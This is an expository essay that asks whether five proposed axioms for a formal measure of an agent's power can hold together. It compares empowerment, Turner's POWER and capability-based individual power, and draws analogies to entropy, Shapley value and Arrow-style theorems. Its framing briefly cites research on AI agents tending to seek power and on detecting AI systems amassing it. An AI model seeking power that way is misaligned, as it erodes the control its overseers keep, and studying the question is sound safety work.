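# Can the proposed requirements for a formal measure of power all hold together?

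## What a measure of power measures and what is asked of it

A formal measure of power is a formula that takes a description of an agent's situation and returns a number, or at least a place in a ranking, for how much the agent can affect the future from there. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program. Philosophers and political theorists have long argued about power in words, but the formulas are recent, and most come from robotics and AI safety research. In an early example, *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a single general quantity to replace the utility functions that designers otherwise had to build and tune for each case.

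AI safety researchers came to the subject with other concerns. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) needed a definition of power to prove anything about the old suspicion that capable agents tend to seek power whatever their goals. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) want to recognise when an AI system is amassing power, and to track how much power people keep as they lose control through many small transfers.

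Several formulas have been proposed as measures of power, and each fails some test that another passes. Turner and colleagues criticize the formula from robotics for its arbitrary time horizon. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticize it for having no clear link to the capability to attain goals. Turner (TurnTrout on the Alignment Forum) has had to respond to the criticism that his own measure depends on how one weights the possible goals. Such criticisms assume that a good measure must meet certain requirements, and five of these recur. Adding options should not lower measured power, and less reliable control should not raise it. No goal should count for more than another. Describing the same situation in finer detail should not change the number, and the ranking should not depend on how far ahead one looks.

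Each of these requirements sounds harmless on its own, but whether one formula can meet all five depends on how they are worded, since each has a weak form and a strong one.

### One choice and a table of probabilities

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state and represents a goal, which the agent pursues by steering towards states with high numbers. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the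 same reward now. The optimal value V(s, R) is the largest expected total discounted reward that any policy can achieve from state s.

Most of the conflicts between the five requirements appear in a much smaller model, in which the agent acts once and the world settles permanently into one outcome. A table can describe this model completely. Suppose an operator in a railway yard has two levers, and a wagon ends up on one of four tracks. The rows of the table give the probability of each track under each action, in three versions of the yard.

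| Version of the yard | Lever | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Track 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure choice | left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slipping lever | left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| | right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Two coin tosses | left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| | right | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An outcome here means a final result as some description of the world records it. Someone has to choose what the description includes, and the table has columns for tracks but none for the weather. When no chance is involved, the agent's menu is the set of outcomes it can bring about for sure. The operator with the sure choice has the menu {track 1, track 2}. When chance is involved, we need a larger set, the feasible set, which contains every probability distribution over outcomes that the agent can bring about. In the table, these are all the rows and all mixtures of rows,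 since the operator can also toss a private coin to decide which lever to pull. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds an account of power on these sets alone, in which an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of distributions.

Using the table means assuming that the agent knows the probabilities and uses its levers as well as anyone could, which is a substantial idealisation. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. In a talk, TurnTrout gave the example of a person facing a dozen soldiers about to shoot. Some bizarre series of twitches would perhaps incapacitate them all, so an excellent policy exists, but nobody could find it. His remedy is to replace the best policy with the one that a given learning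 algorithm would produce for each goal. Heitzig and Potham likewise include a model of actual human behaviour in their measure. Both changes make measured power depend on the agent's skill as well as its situation. Assuming perfect skill makes the requirements simpler to compare, because any loss of power then comes from the table.

### The measures

Empowerment is the formula of Klyubin and colleagues. They treat the link from an agent's actions to what happens next as a communication channel and take its capacity, the most information it can carry. Picture an observer who sees only which track the wagon ends on and tries to work out which lever the operator pulled. The better the observer can do, the more the operator's actions make a difference. In the one-step setting the formula is

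empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(o | a) log₂ [ p(o | a) / p(o) ]

where p(a) is the probability with which the agent takes action a, p(o | a) is the entry in the table, p(o) is the resulting overall probability of outcome o, and the sum runs over all actions and outcomes. For the sure choice, let the operator pull each lever half the time. Then each track comes up half the time, each logarithm is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1, and the total is 1 bit. Pulling the left lever nine times in ten would carry only 0.47 bits, so the maximum is at one half. Nobody expects the operator to behave like this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising behaviour a device for scoring the state, not a model of what the person will do.

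The definition has variants that differ only when the agent takes more than one step. The original version, as written out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), measures how much information a sequence of n actions, fixed in advance, carries about the single observation at the end. Later versions let the agent react as it goes and count information about the whole course of events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of this kind and note that it never gives a lower figure than the original. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes the quantity as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that the agent can induce. A third lever that also sends the wagon to track 1 therefore does not increase it. The paper also reports three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi with 500 possible states. The states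 that stood out were the ones a taxi driver would care about, though the calculation included no fares or destination.

Turner and colleagues instead start from a probability distribution over goals, represented as reward functions. They calculate the optimal value for each reward function and average over the distribution. The simplest distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With the sure choice, the operator sends the wagon to the track with the higher reward for each R, and the expected value of the larger of two uniform draws is 2/3. An operator with one lever would get a single draw, with an expected value of 1/2.

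The average optimal value of the sure choice is not 2/3, however. Counting the reward of the starting state as well, and the reward of the final track over all later steps, it comes to 1/2 + (γ / (1 − γ)) × 2/3. For γ = 0.9 that is 6.5, and for γ = 0.99 it is 66.5, though the yard is the same. Turner and colleagues object to both parts of this. The agent gets credit for the reward of the state it starts in, over which it has no control, and the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their rescaled measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, removes both:

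POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [ V(s, R) − R(s) ]

In the one-step setting, this reduces to the best expected reward available from any row of the table, averaged over reward functions. For the sure choice, it is 2/3 at every discount rate.

Reachability and attainable utility are two older, related ideas. In its simplest form, reachability is the number of states the agent can get to, which is two for the sure choice. Attainable utility is the optimal value for one reward function, so if track 1 is worth 0.2 and track 2 is worth 0.7, the attainable utility is 0.7. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) uses attainable utility to restrain an agent by penalising it for changing its ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks, and reports careful behaviour even when the tasks are randomly generated. To turn a list of attainable utilities into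 a measure of power, one has to combine them, and averaging them over a distribution over reward functions gives average optimal value again.

Heitzig and Potham combine them differently. Their goals are events, such as "the wagon ends on track 1", and for each goal g in a family of candidates they take the capability C(g), the probability that the agent would attain g if it were pursuing g. Individual power is then

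individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

with the sum running over the goal family. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, a condition that follows, like the rest of the formula, from a list of axioms. In the full version C(g) also shrinks with the time it takes to attain the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow the plain probability too, and with one step there is no reason to use anything else. If the goals are the single tracks, the sure choice gives capabilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the sum is 2 whatever ζ may be, and individual power is 1 bit.

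| Measure | One sure outcome | Two sure outcomes | k sure outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | log₂ k bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 1/2 | 2/3 | k/(k + 1) |
| Reachability, as a count | 1 | 2 | k |
| Individual power, single outcomes as goals | 0 bits | 1 bit | log₂ k bits |

The four measures rank all one-step situations in the same order when no outcome depends on chance and everyone accepts the same list of outcomes. The values they assign still differ. Under uniform rewards, an agent with no choice has a POWER of 1/2 but an empowerment of zero, and POWER can never exceed 1, however many options the agent has. The requirements below therefore constrain only how a measure orders situations, or when it must treat two of them as equal, and not how far apart their values are. The rankings can differ when outcomes depend on chance, when they are described at different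 levels of detail, or when situations involve more than one step.

### Five requirements, each in two forms

| Requirement | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A larger feasible set never means less power | A larger feasible set always means more power |
| Reliability sensitivity | Less dependable control never means more power | Less dependable control always means less power |
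| Goal independence | All candidate goals count alike (neutrality) | No goals, and no weights on goals, enter the measure |
| Redescription invariance | Splitting outcomes by a detail outside the agent's control changes nothing | Splitting outcomes by any detail changes nothing, even one the agent can set |
| Horizon robustness | Delaying two situations equally leaves their order alone | The order of any two situations is the same at every time horizon and every discount rate |

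Monotonicity has the clearest precedent. Tarsney's first definition uses the strong form, in which one situation confers at least as much power as another if its feasible set includes the other's, and strictly more if the inclusion is strict. Abel and colleagues make a related observation about empowerment, that restricting an agent's actions, memory or computing budget reduces its ability to influence what comes next.

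The two forms differ only when outcomes are uncertain, which makes the difference easy to overlook. Suppose a yard has three tracks, and its left lever gives probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 while its right lever gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its empowerment is about 0.45 bits. Adding a third lever with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 enlarges the feasible set, because no mixture of the old levers puts more than 0.1 on track 3. An operator who wants the wagon on track 3 now has twice the chance of getting it there. Yet empowerment does not change, because the new lever's results are too similar to a blend of the others for the best signalling strategy to use it. Empowerment therefore meets the weak form but not the strong one. Average optimal value meets both, provided that the distribution over reward functions rules nothing out. The reason is in Tarsney's proof about random agents. For any distribution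 over outcomes outside the old feasible set, some reward function makes it strictly better than everything inside, and so do all reward functions close to that one.

The reliability requirement first needs a definition of "less dependable", which can be read in two ways. On one reading, control is less dependable when the action is harder to infer from the result. When the slipping lever sends the wagon to the wrong track one time in ten, the observer can no longer be sure which lever the operator pulled, and empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. On the other reading, control is less dependable when the agent is less sure of attaining a goal it has chosen. The slipping lever is a loss on this reading too. Each of two goals now has a capability of 0.9, and with ζ = 2 individual power drops from 1 bit to log₂ 1.62, about 0.70.

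The readings give different results for the two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, hold that a person who chooses between two certain outcomes has more power than one who chooses between two coin tosses, and they use the same case in the 2026 paper to explain what they want from a measure. The coin tosses offer four goals, each with a chance of one half, while the sure choice offers two goals with certainty, so the chances add up to 2 in both cases. With ζ = 1, individual power is 1 bit for both, which satisfies the weak form. With ζ = 2, the coin tosses score log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 and the sure choice still scores 1 bit, so the strong form holds as well. Empowerment is 1 bit in both versions of the yard, because left always ends on track 1 or 2 and right always on track 3 or 4, so the observer can still tell left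 from right every time. That is enough for someone who cares about telling actions apart, but not for someone who cares about attaining goals, because the operator can no longer be sure of putting a wagon on any particular track.

Empowerment was originally meant to be goal-independent in a strong sense. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, call it task-independent, meaning that evaluating it requires no specific goal or external reward. A weaker form of goal independence allows a measure to refer to goals, provided that none is favored over another. In Tarsney's version, two feasible sets confer equal power if relabeling the outcomes turns one into the other, because a notion of power meant for predicting agents with unknown goals should not depend on which outcomes they control. On this view, an operator who can choose between tracks 1 and 2 has exactly as much power as one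 who can choose between tracks 3 and 4. Heitzig and Potham similarly ask that only the spread of capabilities across the goal family matter, not which goal has which capability.

POWER as such satisfies neither form. Turner and colleagues say that it is sensitive to the choice of reward distribution. If the distribution puts all the reward on a state from which there is no escape, that state gets maximal POWER. Oliver Habryka raised the same issue after Turner's talk, saying that averaging over goals requires a measure on the space of goals, and that with a strange enough measure the appearance of power may vanish. TurnTrout replied that one can draw rewards independently from the same distribution for every state, or use the maximum-entropy distribution, and so recover neutrality without knowing much about which goals are reasonable. With that choice, POWER does treat outcomes alike. Turner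 and colleagues also have a method that avoids choosing a single distribution. They take any distribution together with all the versions of it produced by permuting the states, and check whether one situation has more POWER than another under at least half of those for which the two situations' POWER differs.

Neutrality does not settle who writes the list of goals. Individual power gives every goal on the list equal weight, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the formula needs no belief about which of them the person really holds. But in the sure choice, adding the goal "track 1 or track 2" to the list raises the sum from 2 to 3, though nothing in the yard changes.

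The list of outcomes is a choice, just like the list of goals, and redescription invariance requires that a measure of power not depend on that choice. Each outcome can be split into finer ones that also record some further detail. In an uncontrolled split, the agent cannot influence the detail, such as how an unrelated coin lands. Track 1 becomes "track 1 and heads" and "track 1 and tails", and each new entry in the table is the old entry multiplied by a probability that is the same for every action. In a controllable split, the agent can set the detail. For example, the operator might always have been able to leave the yard lamp on or off, although the table ignored it. Recording the lamp's state turns two outcomes into four and two distinguishable actions into four, so empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2.

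The weak form is hard to dispute, since nothing the agent can do has changed and the new detail is pure noise. The strong form is more contentious. In its favour, the operator has gained nothing since yesterday. A modeller has only started recording the lamp, and any situation has endless details like it. But the operator does control the lamp, so one could argue that the coarser table had understated the operator's power all along. This dependence on detail can even be useful to people who work with empowerment. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent that counts only part of its sensor input can focus its empowerment on chosen aspects of the world.

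Of the five requirements, this one has the least evidence that anyone has asked for it. The clearest evidence is in a 2025 footnote by Heitzig and Potham, who considered identifying goals with single states but decided against it, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". In the 2026 paper, they mention that axioms on model refinement could help characterize their notion of capability, but leave them out because they would need complicated extra notation.

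Horizon robustness applies only to situations that unfold over time, so it has no content in the one-step setting. The requirement is motivated by Turner and colleagues' objection to empowerment, which requires a choice of n, the number of steps to look ahead. They give a small environment in which empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd, so it does not converge as n grows. Their own measure, POWER, also varies with the discount rate γ, but continuously, right up to γ = 1. A small enough error in γ therefore changes POWER only slightly, but the ranking of two situations can still depend on γ, because two continuous curves can cross.

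Heitzig and Potham ask for much less than full robustness. Their condition, delay invariance, says that multiplying all of an agent's capabilities by the same discount factor should not change how situations compare. If two states each lead inevitably to a later state, and do so equally fast, they must be ranked in the same order as those later states. This is sensible, but it does not cover the comparisons that cause trouble. Suppose one situation offers two outcomes tomorrow and another offers ten outcomes next year. Delaying both by a week does not settle which ranks higher, while changing γ may well reverse their order, which full robustness would forbid.

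### The nearest existing theorem

Of the published results, Heitzig and Potham's derivation of individual power comes closest to covering all five requirements. It uses seven axioms, which determine the formula up to the choice of unit and of ζ. The axioms include neutrality, the strong form of reliability on the attainment reading, and indifference to a common delay. Another axiom requires individual power to increase strictly with every capability. This resembles monotonicity but differs from it, because the capabilities come from a model of how a person behaves, and in that model a person with more options may handle them worse. The axioms do not include redescription or any robustness to the horizon beyond indifference to a common delay.

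The other theorems cover less. Tarsney's theorems concern inclusion and neutrality in decision trees where only the final outcomes count, so discounting never arises. Abel and colleagues set out desiderata for a companion notion, plasticity, the degree to which an agent's observations influence its actions, but they say their list falls short of a complete axiomatic characterisation. No published theorem appears to treat the five requirements together, either by proving that they determine a measure or by proving that no measure can satisfy them all.

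## What uniqueness and impossibility theorems show

Mathematicians and economists have proved uniqueness and impossibility theorems about quantities other than power. A uniqueness theorem starts from a list of requirements, usually called axioms, and shows that exactly one formula meets them all, perhaps up to the choice of unit. An impossibility theorem shows that no formula meets them all. Neither kind settles much by itself. A uniqueness result usually depends mostly on one axiom, and anyone who doubts that axiom can doubt the formula. An impossibility may disappear when someone narrows the range of cases or restates one axiom.

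### Entropy and the grouping rule

Entropy is a number H for how uncertain one is about an event, given only the probabilities of its possible results. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked three things of it. H should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all results are equally likely, more results should mean more uncertainty. And if one breaks a choice into two successive choices, the total uncertainty should be that of the first choice plus that of the second, weighted by how often the second choice arises. The last condition is the grouping rule. Shannon proved that only one formula meets all three:

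H = −K Σ p log p

where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Shannon's example has three results with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can draw among them directly. Or one can toss a fair coin to decide between the first result and the other two, and then, half the time, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The grouping rule requires that

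H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

In bits, the left side is 1.46 and the right side is 1 + ½ × 0.92, which is also 1.46.

The grouping rule also comes close to producing the formula unaided. Write A(n) for the uncertainty of n equally likely results. One can pick one of twelve results by picking one of three groups and then one of its four members, so A(12) = A(3) + A(4). The same holds for any product, and an increasing function that turns products into sums in this way must be a logarithm. Now put six equally likely balls into groups of three, two and one. Drawing a ball amounts to drawing a group, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then a ball from that group:

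A(6) = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ A(3) + ⅓ A(2) + ⅙ A(1)

With A(n) = log₂ n, this gives H = 2.58 − 0.79 − 0.33 = 1.46 bits. The same method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

*Additive Entropies of Partitions* (2012) describes grouping as the "almost defining property" of Shannon entropy. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) shows that imposing the grouping rule only on the splitting of one result into two is equivalent to imposing it in general. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) reviews a later list of four axioms and similarly concludes that three are basic regularity conditions and the key axiom is the one about combining uncertainties.

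What happens without grouping is clear from Rényi (1961), in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*. Suppose one asks only for additivity, which means that the uncertainty of two independent experiments is the sum of their separate uncertainties. This follows from grouping but is much weaker, because it covers no case in which the second choice depends on the first. A whole family of formulas then qualifies, one for each positive number α other than 1:

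H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) log₂ Σ p^α

For independent experiments the probabilities multiply, so the sums multiply and their logarithms add. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon's. With α = 2, the entropy in Shannon's example is 1.36 bits for a direct draw but 1.42 bits when the two steps are added up, so grouping fails. Rényi pointed out that other formulas are also additive, such as averages of members of the family.

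The choice of α can change how distributions rank by uncertainty, not just the scale. For example, suppose a four-sided die lands on one side with probability 0.7 and on each of the others with probability 0.1. It is more uncertain than a fair coin by Shannon's formula, at 1.36 bits against 1, but less uncertain with α = 2, at 0.94 bits against 1. Without grouping, the remaining requirements therefore don't determine a single ranking.

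Rényi recovered uniqueness by adding another structural axiom. He extended entropy to incomplete distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than 1, and required the entropy of two such distributions combined to be an average of their separate entropies. An ordinary weighted average leads to Shannon's formula, while an exponential average leads to H_α. The value of α is still a free choice, because it depends on which exponential one picks for the average.

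Like Rényi's entropy, individual power has a free parameter, the exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham's axioms do not fix. Concentrating capability on a few goals raises individual power, but when α is above 1, concentrating probability on a few results lowers Rényi's entropy because the factor 1 / (1 − α) is negative.

Empowerment uses Shannon's formula, but Shannon's theorem does not make it the unique measure of power, because the theorem's three conditions concern uncertainty, not agents or what they can do. Grouping requires entropy to rise when outcomes are split by something uncontrolled, such as the unrelated coin toss, while the weak form of redescription invariance requires measured power to stay the same. Empowerment does stay the same, because it is the difference between two entropies, the observer's uncertainty about the outcome before and after learning which lever the operator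 pulled. The coin toss adds the same amount to both.

Shannon wrote that his theory did not need the uniqueness theorem, and that the "real justification" of his definitions would "reside in their implications". For example, he proved that if a source produces H bits per symbol and a channel carries C bits per second, one can send symbols over the channel at a rate close to C/H per second, but no faster than C/H. A formula for power could gain support in the same way, from theorems or experiments that connect its values with what agents go on to do, whatever axioms it satisfies.

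Whether an axiom picks out a single measure can also depend on how strictly it is read. Korbel describes Shore and Johnson's axioms for inferring a probability distribution by maximising entropy. One of them is that it should not matter whether independent systems are treated separately or together. This may mean only that both procedures give the same distribution for each system, and Uffink showed that this reading allows a broad family of entropies. A much stricter reading requires the joint distribution to be the product of the separate ones.

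### The Shapley value and the demand that power add up

Lloyd Shapley's theorem of 1953 concerns games in which players form coalitions. A function v gives the worth v(S) that each coalition S can secure, and the question is what number to assign to each player. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, set out four axioms that single out one answer:

- **Full division**, or efficiency: the players' numbers add up to the worth of the coalition of all players.
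- **Symmetry**: two players who contribute equally to every coalition get the same number.
- **Dummy player**: a player who contributes nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity**: if one adds the worths from two games, each player's number in the combined game is the sum of that player's numbers in the two.

The only formula that meets all four, for a game with n players, is

value of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

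where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The formula is easier to understand as an average. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and note how much each adds to the worth of those already present. The Shapley value is the player's average contribution over all orders.

Suppose a committee has three members. A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 otherwise. The members can join a coalition in six orders. A supplies the deciding votes in the four orders where A comes second or third, B only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

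The Banzhaf value also averages contributions, but it gives every coalition of the other players the same weight, 1/2^(n−1). B and C can form four coalitions, counting the empty one, and A turns three of them from losing to winning. B and C each make a difference only when joining A alone.

| Index | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
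| Banzhaf, rescaled | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity, and fails only full division. Dividing its numbers by their sum makes them add up to 1, but that sum differs from game to game, so the rescaled index is no longer additive.

So the choice between the two depends on whether power should add up to a fixed total. This is plausible if the players are dividing a prize, but much less so if the number is supposed to describe how often a player's vote makes a difference. These may be two different notions of voting power. For an agent alone in a railway yard, there is no total to divide. In the measures described above, several agents can all gain power at once when each gets more options, so those measures have no obvious counterpart to full division.

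Several lists of axioms lead to the Shapley value. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses three axioms, merging the dummy axiom into efficiency. Bardier (2025), in *The probability of satisfying axioms*, follows a characterisation by Young and replaces both additivity and the dummy axiom with the condition that the number assigned to a player depends only on what the player contributes to each coalition. All of these lists include efficiency, which is also the axiom that excludes Banzhaf.

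Bardier's version needed a new proof because it covers a restricted class of games, and Young's proof relies on games outside that class. In general, restricting the domain means that rival formulas have to meet the requirements in fewer cases, so a formula that is unique over all games may not be unique over some of them. A uniqueness proof for power would also have to state which situations it covers, and a proof for one-step choices might not hold for long sequences of decisions, or vice versa.

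The five requirements on power are modest compared with grouping and full division. They only rank situations or equate them, and none gives the power of a complicated situation in terms of the power of its parts. When chance plays no role, neutrality and strict monotonicity are still enough to force a ranking by the number of options. In general, though, the five requirements probably allow many formulas where they are consistent at all. If a theorem leaves only one formula, it probably relies on a further axiom about how power combines, and a sceptic should examine that axiom first.

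### How impossibilities depend on the question

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from around 1950, is about turning individual rankings into a collective one. A rule takes every voter's ranking of the alternatives and returns a ranking for society. As Yamamoto (2023), in *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem*, states it, all the rankings must be complete, so that they compare every pair, and transitive, so that x ranks above z whenever x ranks above y and y above z. Four conditions follow:

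- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so must society.
- Society's ranking of x and y may depend only on how the voters rank x and y, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always become society's.

With at least two voters and at least three alternatives, no rule satisfies all of this.

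Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If one voter ranks x above y above z, another y above z above x, and a third z above x above y, then two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

The theorem needs the third alternative. With only two, exactly one rule meets a similar list of demands. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi 2021) presents May's result that, for an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike, and never turns a winner into a loser because someone ranks it higher. Suppose x could win with two votes out of five. Equal treatment means that y could then win with any two votes, so x would lose with three. But an extra vote should not turn x from a winner into a loser.

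People have escaped from Arrow's theorem by giving up one or another of its assumptions, and each escape has a rough counterpart for power.

| Assumption given up | Escape in voting | Counterpart for power |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every case | Allow only preferences that fall off on both sides of a favourite along a common line; majority rule then produces no circles | Consider only situations without chance, or with a single step |
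| The ranking covers every pair | Rank x above y only if everyone prefers x | Rank one situation above another only if its feasible set includes the other's |
| Other alternatives are irrelevant | Give points for each place in a voter's ranking | Let a comparison depend on which other goals or outcomes are on the list |
| Only rankings enter | Add up comparable strengths of preference | Put weights on goals |

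The points system known as the Borda count avoids the impossibility result, but its ranking of two options can depend on where voters place a third. Suppose three voters rank the options x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, y beats x by 7 to 6. If the two voters change their ranking to y, x, z, then x beats y by 8 to 7, even though no voter has changed their preference between x and y. A measure of power that counts goals has a similar weakness, since adding goals to the list can reverse which of two situations ranks higher.

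In 2002 Jon Kleinberg proved an impossibility theorem about clustering, the task of sorting points into groups using only the distances between them. He considered three requirements for a clustering method. Scale invariance requires that the groups stay the same when all distances are multiplied by the same factor. Richness requires that every possible grouping be produced by some set of distances. Consistency requires that the groups stay the same when distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but no method meets all three.

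Richness implies that the method puts every point in its own group for some table of distances, and puts all the points in one group for another table. We can shrink the distances in the first table by a common factor until each is below the matching distance in the second. Scale invariance keeps the points in separate groups. We can then stretch the distances until they equal those in the second table. Every stretched distance is between two groups, so consistency also keeps the points separate. But the method puts them all in one group for the second table, which is a contradiction.

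Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David replied in 2008 that the conflict came largely from Kleinberg's choice to study methods that output one grouping. They instead considered a measure of how good a given grouping is. For such a measure, consistency requires that shrinking distances within groups and stretching those between them should not make that grouping worse. In this form, the three demands hold together. In the argument above, stretching the distances may improve the grouping with every point alone while improving some other grouping even more, so the best grouping can change without any violation. This solves the problem for someone who wants to score groupings, but not for someone who wants the output to stay fixed.

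Similar moves are available for power. For example, the measure could take a time horizon as an input along with the situation. Two situations could then rank in opposite orders at different horizons without inconsistency. But this would give a separate ranking for each horizon, and anyone who needs a single ranking would still have to choose one or combine them.

### Letting a computer look for conflicts

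Finding such conflicts by hand is slow and error-prone. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) used a computer to search for them in a problem close to the ranking of menus. The problem is how to extend a person's ranking of single objects to sets of objects. Kannai and Peleg had shown in 1984 that two natural principles, dominance and independence, conflict when there are six or more objects. Under dominance, adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Under independence, if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both does not reverse their order.

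The method turns each statement of the form "set A ranks at least as high as set B" into a variable that is true or false. For a fixed number of objects, each axiom becomes a long list of constraints on these variables. A program called a SAT solver then checks whether any assignment of true and false meets all the constraints, that is, whether any ranking satisfies all the axioms. Six objects allow about 10^97 rankings, too many to try one by one, but the solver confirmed Kannai and Peleg's theorem in about five seconds. Geist and Endriss also proved that, for axioms of a certain logical form, a conflict at a small number of objects persists at every larger number, so checking one small case can prove a general theorem.

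The search covered about a million combinations of 20 axioms, with up to eight objects, and took roughly a day. It found 84 minimal impossibilities, each of which becomes consistent if one drops any axiom or removes an object. Many are variants of known results, and one is the obvious clash between liking and disliking uncertainty. Others were new, including one that involves four axioms from a uniqueness theorem Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu published in 2000. They had claimed that a particular ranking is the only one that satisfies all four. Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that this ranking violates one of the axioms, and the search showed that no transitive ranking satisfies all four.

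The proof fits in a few lines. Let a be better than b, b better than c, and c better than d.

1. Uncertainty aversion prefers a middling object for certain to a set with a better and a worse one, so {b} ranks above {a, c}. After one adds d to both, independence keeps {b, d} at least as high as {a, c, d}.
2. A simple form of dominance ranks {c, d} above {d}. After one adds a to both, independence keeps {a, c, d} at least as high as {a, d}.
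3. Improving the better object in a pair improves the pair, so {a, d} ranks above {b, d}.

Steps 2 and 3 imply that {a, c, d} is strictly above {b, d}, which contradicts step 1. Each axiom is easy to accept on its own, and experts had accepted all four together in print.

The 84 theorems do not carry over directly to power, because they are about sets of outcomes that might happen to someone who cannot choose among them. Adding a bad outcome makes such a set worse, whereas monotonicity requires that adding an option to a menu, from which the person does choose, never lowers power. Geist and Endriss describe menus, which they call opportunity sets, as a promising target for the same method, and they knew of no impossibility results about menus.

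To apply Geist and Endriss's method to power, one would replace their axioms with the requirements on menus. They could not express their version of neutrality in their logical language, but the difficulty is smaller for power. With a fixed list of outcomes, neutrality is a long list of equalities, one for each menu and each relabeling, which a solver can handle. Neutrality also carries over from longer lists of outcomes to shorter ones. Any relabeling of a short list is also a relabeling of a longer one that leaves the extra outcomes alone, so a neutral ranking of menus over the long list remains neutral when restricted to the short one. If the requirements conflict for three or four outcomes, they would therefore also conflict for more.

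Redescription invariance would take more work because it links menus over two different lists of outcomes, so the program would need both lists and a table showing which outcome splits into which. Reliability and the time horizon are harder still because they involve probabilities and discount rates, which can take infinitely many values. One could limit the search to a few values, such as multiples of one quarter. A conflict at those values would prove impossibility for the full range too, since any measure for the full range must also handle them. If the search found no conflict, one might still exist at the values left out.

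### Conflicts by degree

Uniqueness and impossibility theorems both treat an axiom as something a rule either satisfies in every case or fails. Bardier proposes measuring how often it holds, by putting a probability distribution over cases and computing the chance that a rule satisfies each axiom and each combination of axioms. In one of Bardier's examples, a rule always satisfies one axiom, satisfies a second with probability 0.8 and a third with probability 0.4, and satisfies all three with probability 0.35. The overall degree of incompatibility is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

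Bardier uses the Shapley formula to divide this figure among the axioms, treating the axioms as players and the loss in probability as the total they share. Dividing the figure fully makes sense here because there is a definite total to explain. In the example, the formula assigns 0 to the axiom that always holds, 0.125 to the second and 0.525 to the third.

If the second and third axioms held independently, both would hold with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. In the example, both hold slightly more often, with probability 0.35. The incompatibility is therefore high because the rule often fails the third axiom, not because the axioms conflict. Detecting a conflict requires counting the cases in which at least one acceptable result exists, which Bardier offers as another way to interpret the probabilities.

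For power, most of the cases would be pairs of situations. One could generate many small decision problems at random and record, for instance, how often POWER's ranking of two situations changes as γ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. This would show whether failures of horizon robustness are common or limited to contrived examples. The answer would depend on how one generated the problems. The ranking might rarely change in random problems but often change in the situations for which people want a measure of power, such as those where an agent can give up options now to gain many more later.

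## The case that axioms single out one measure

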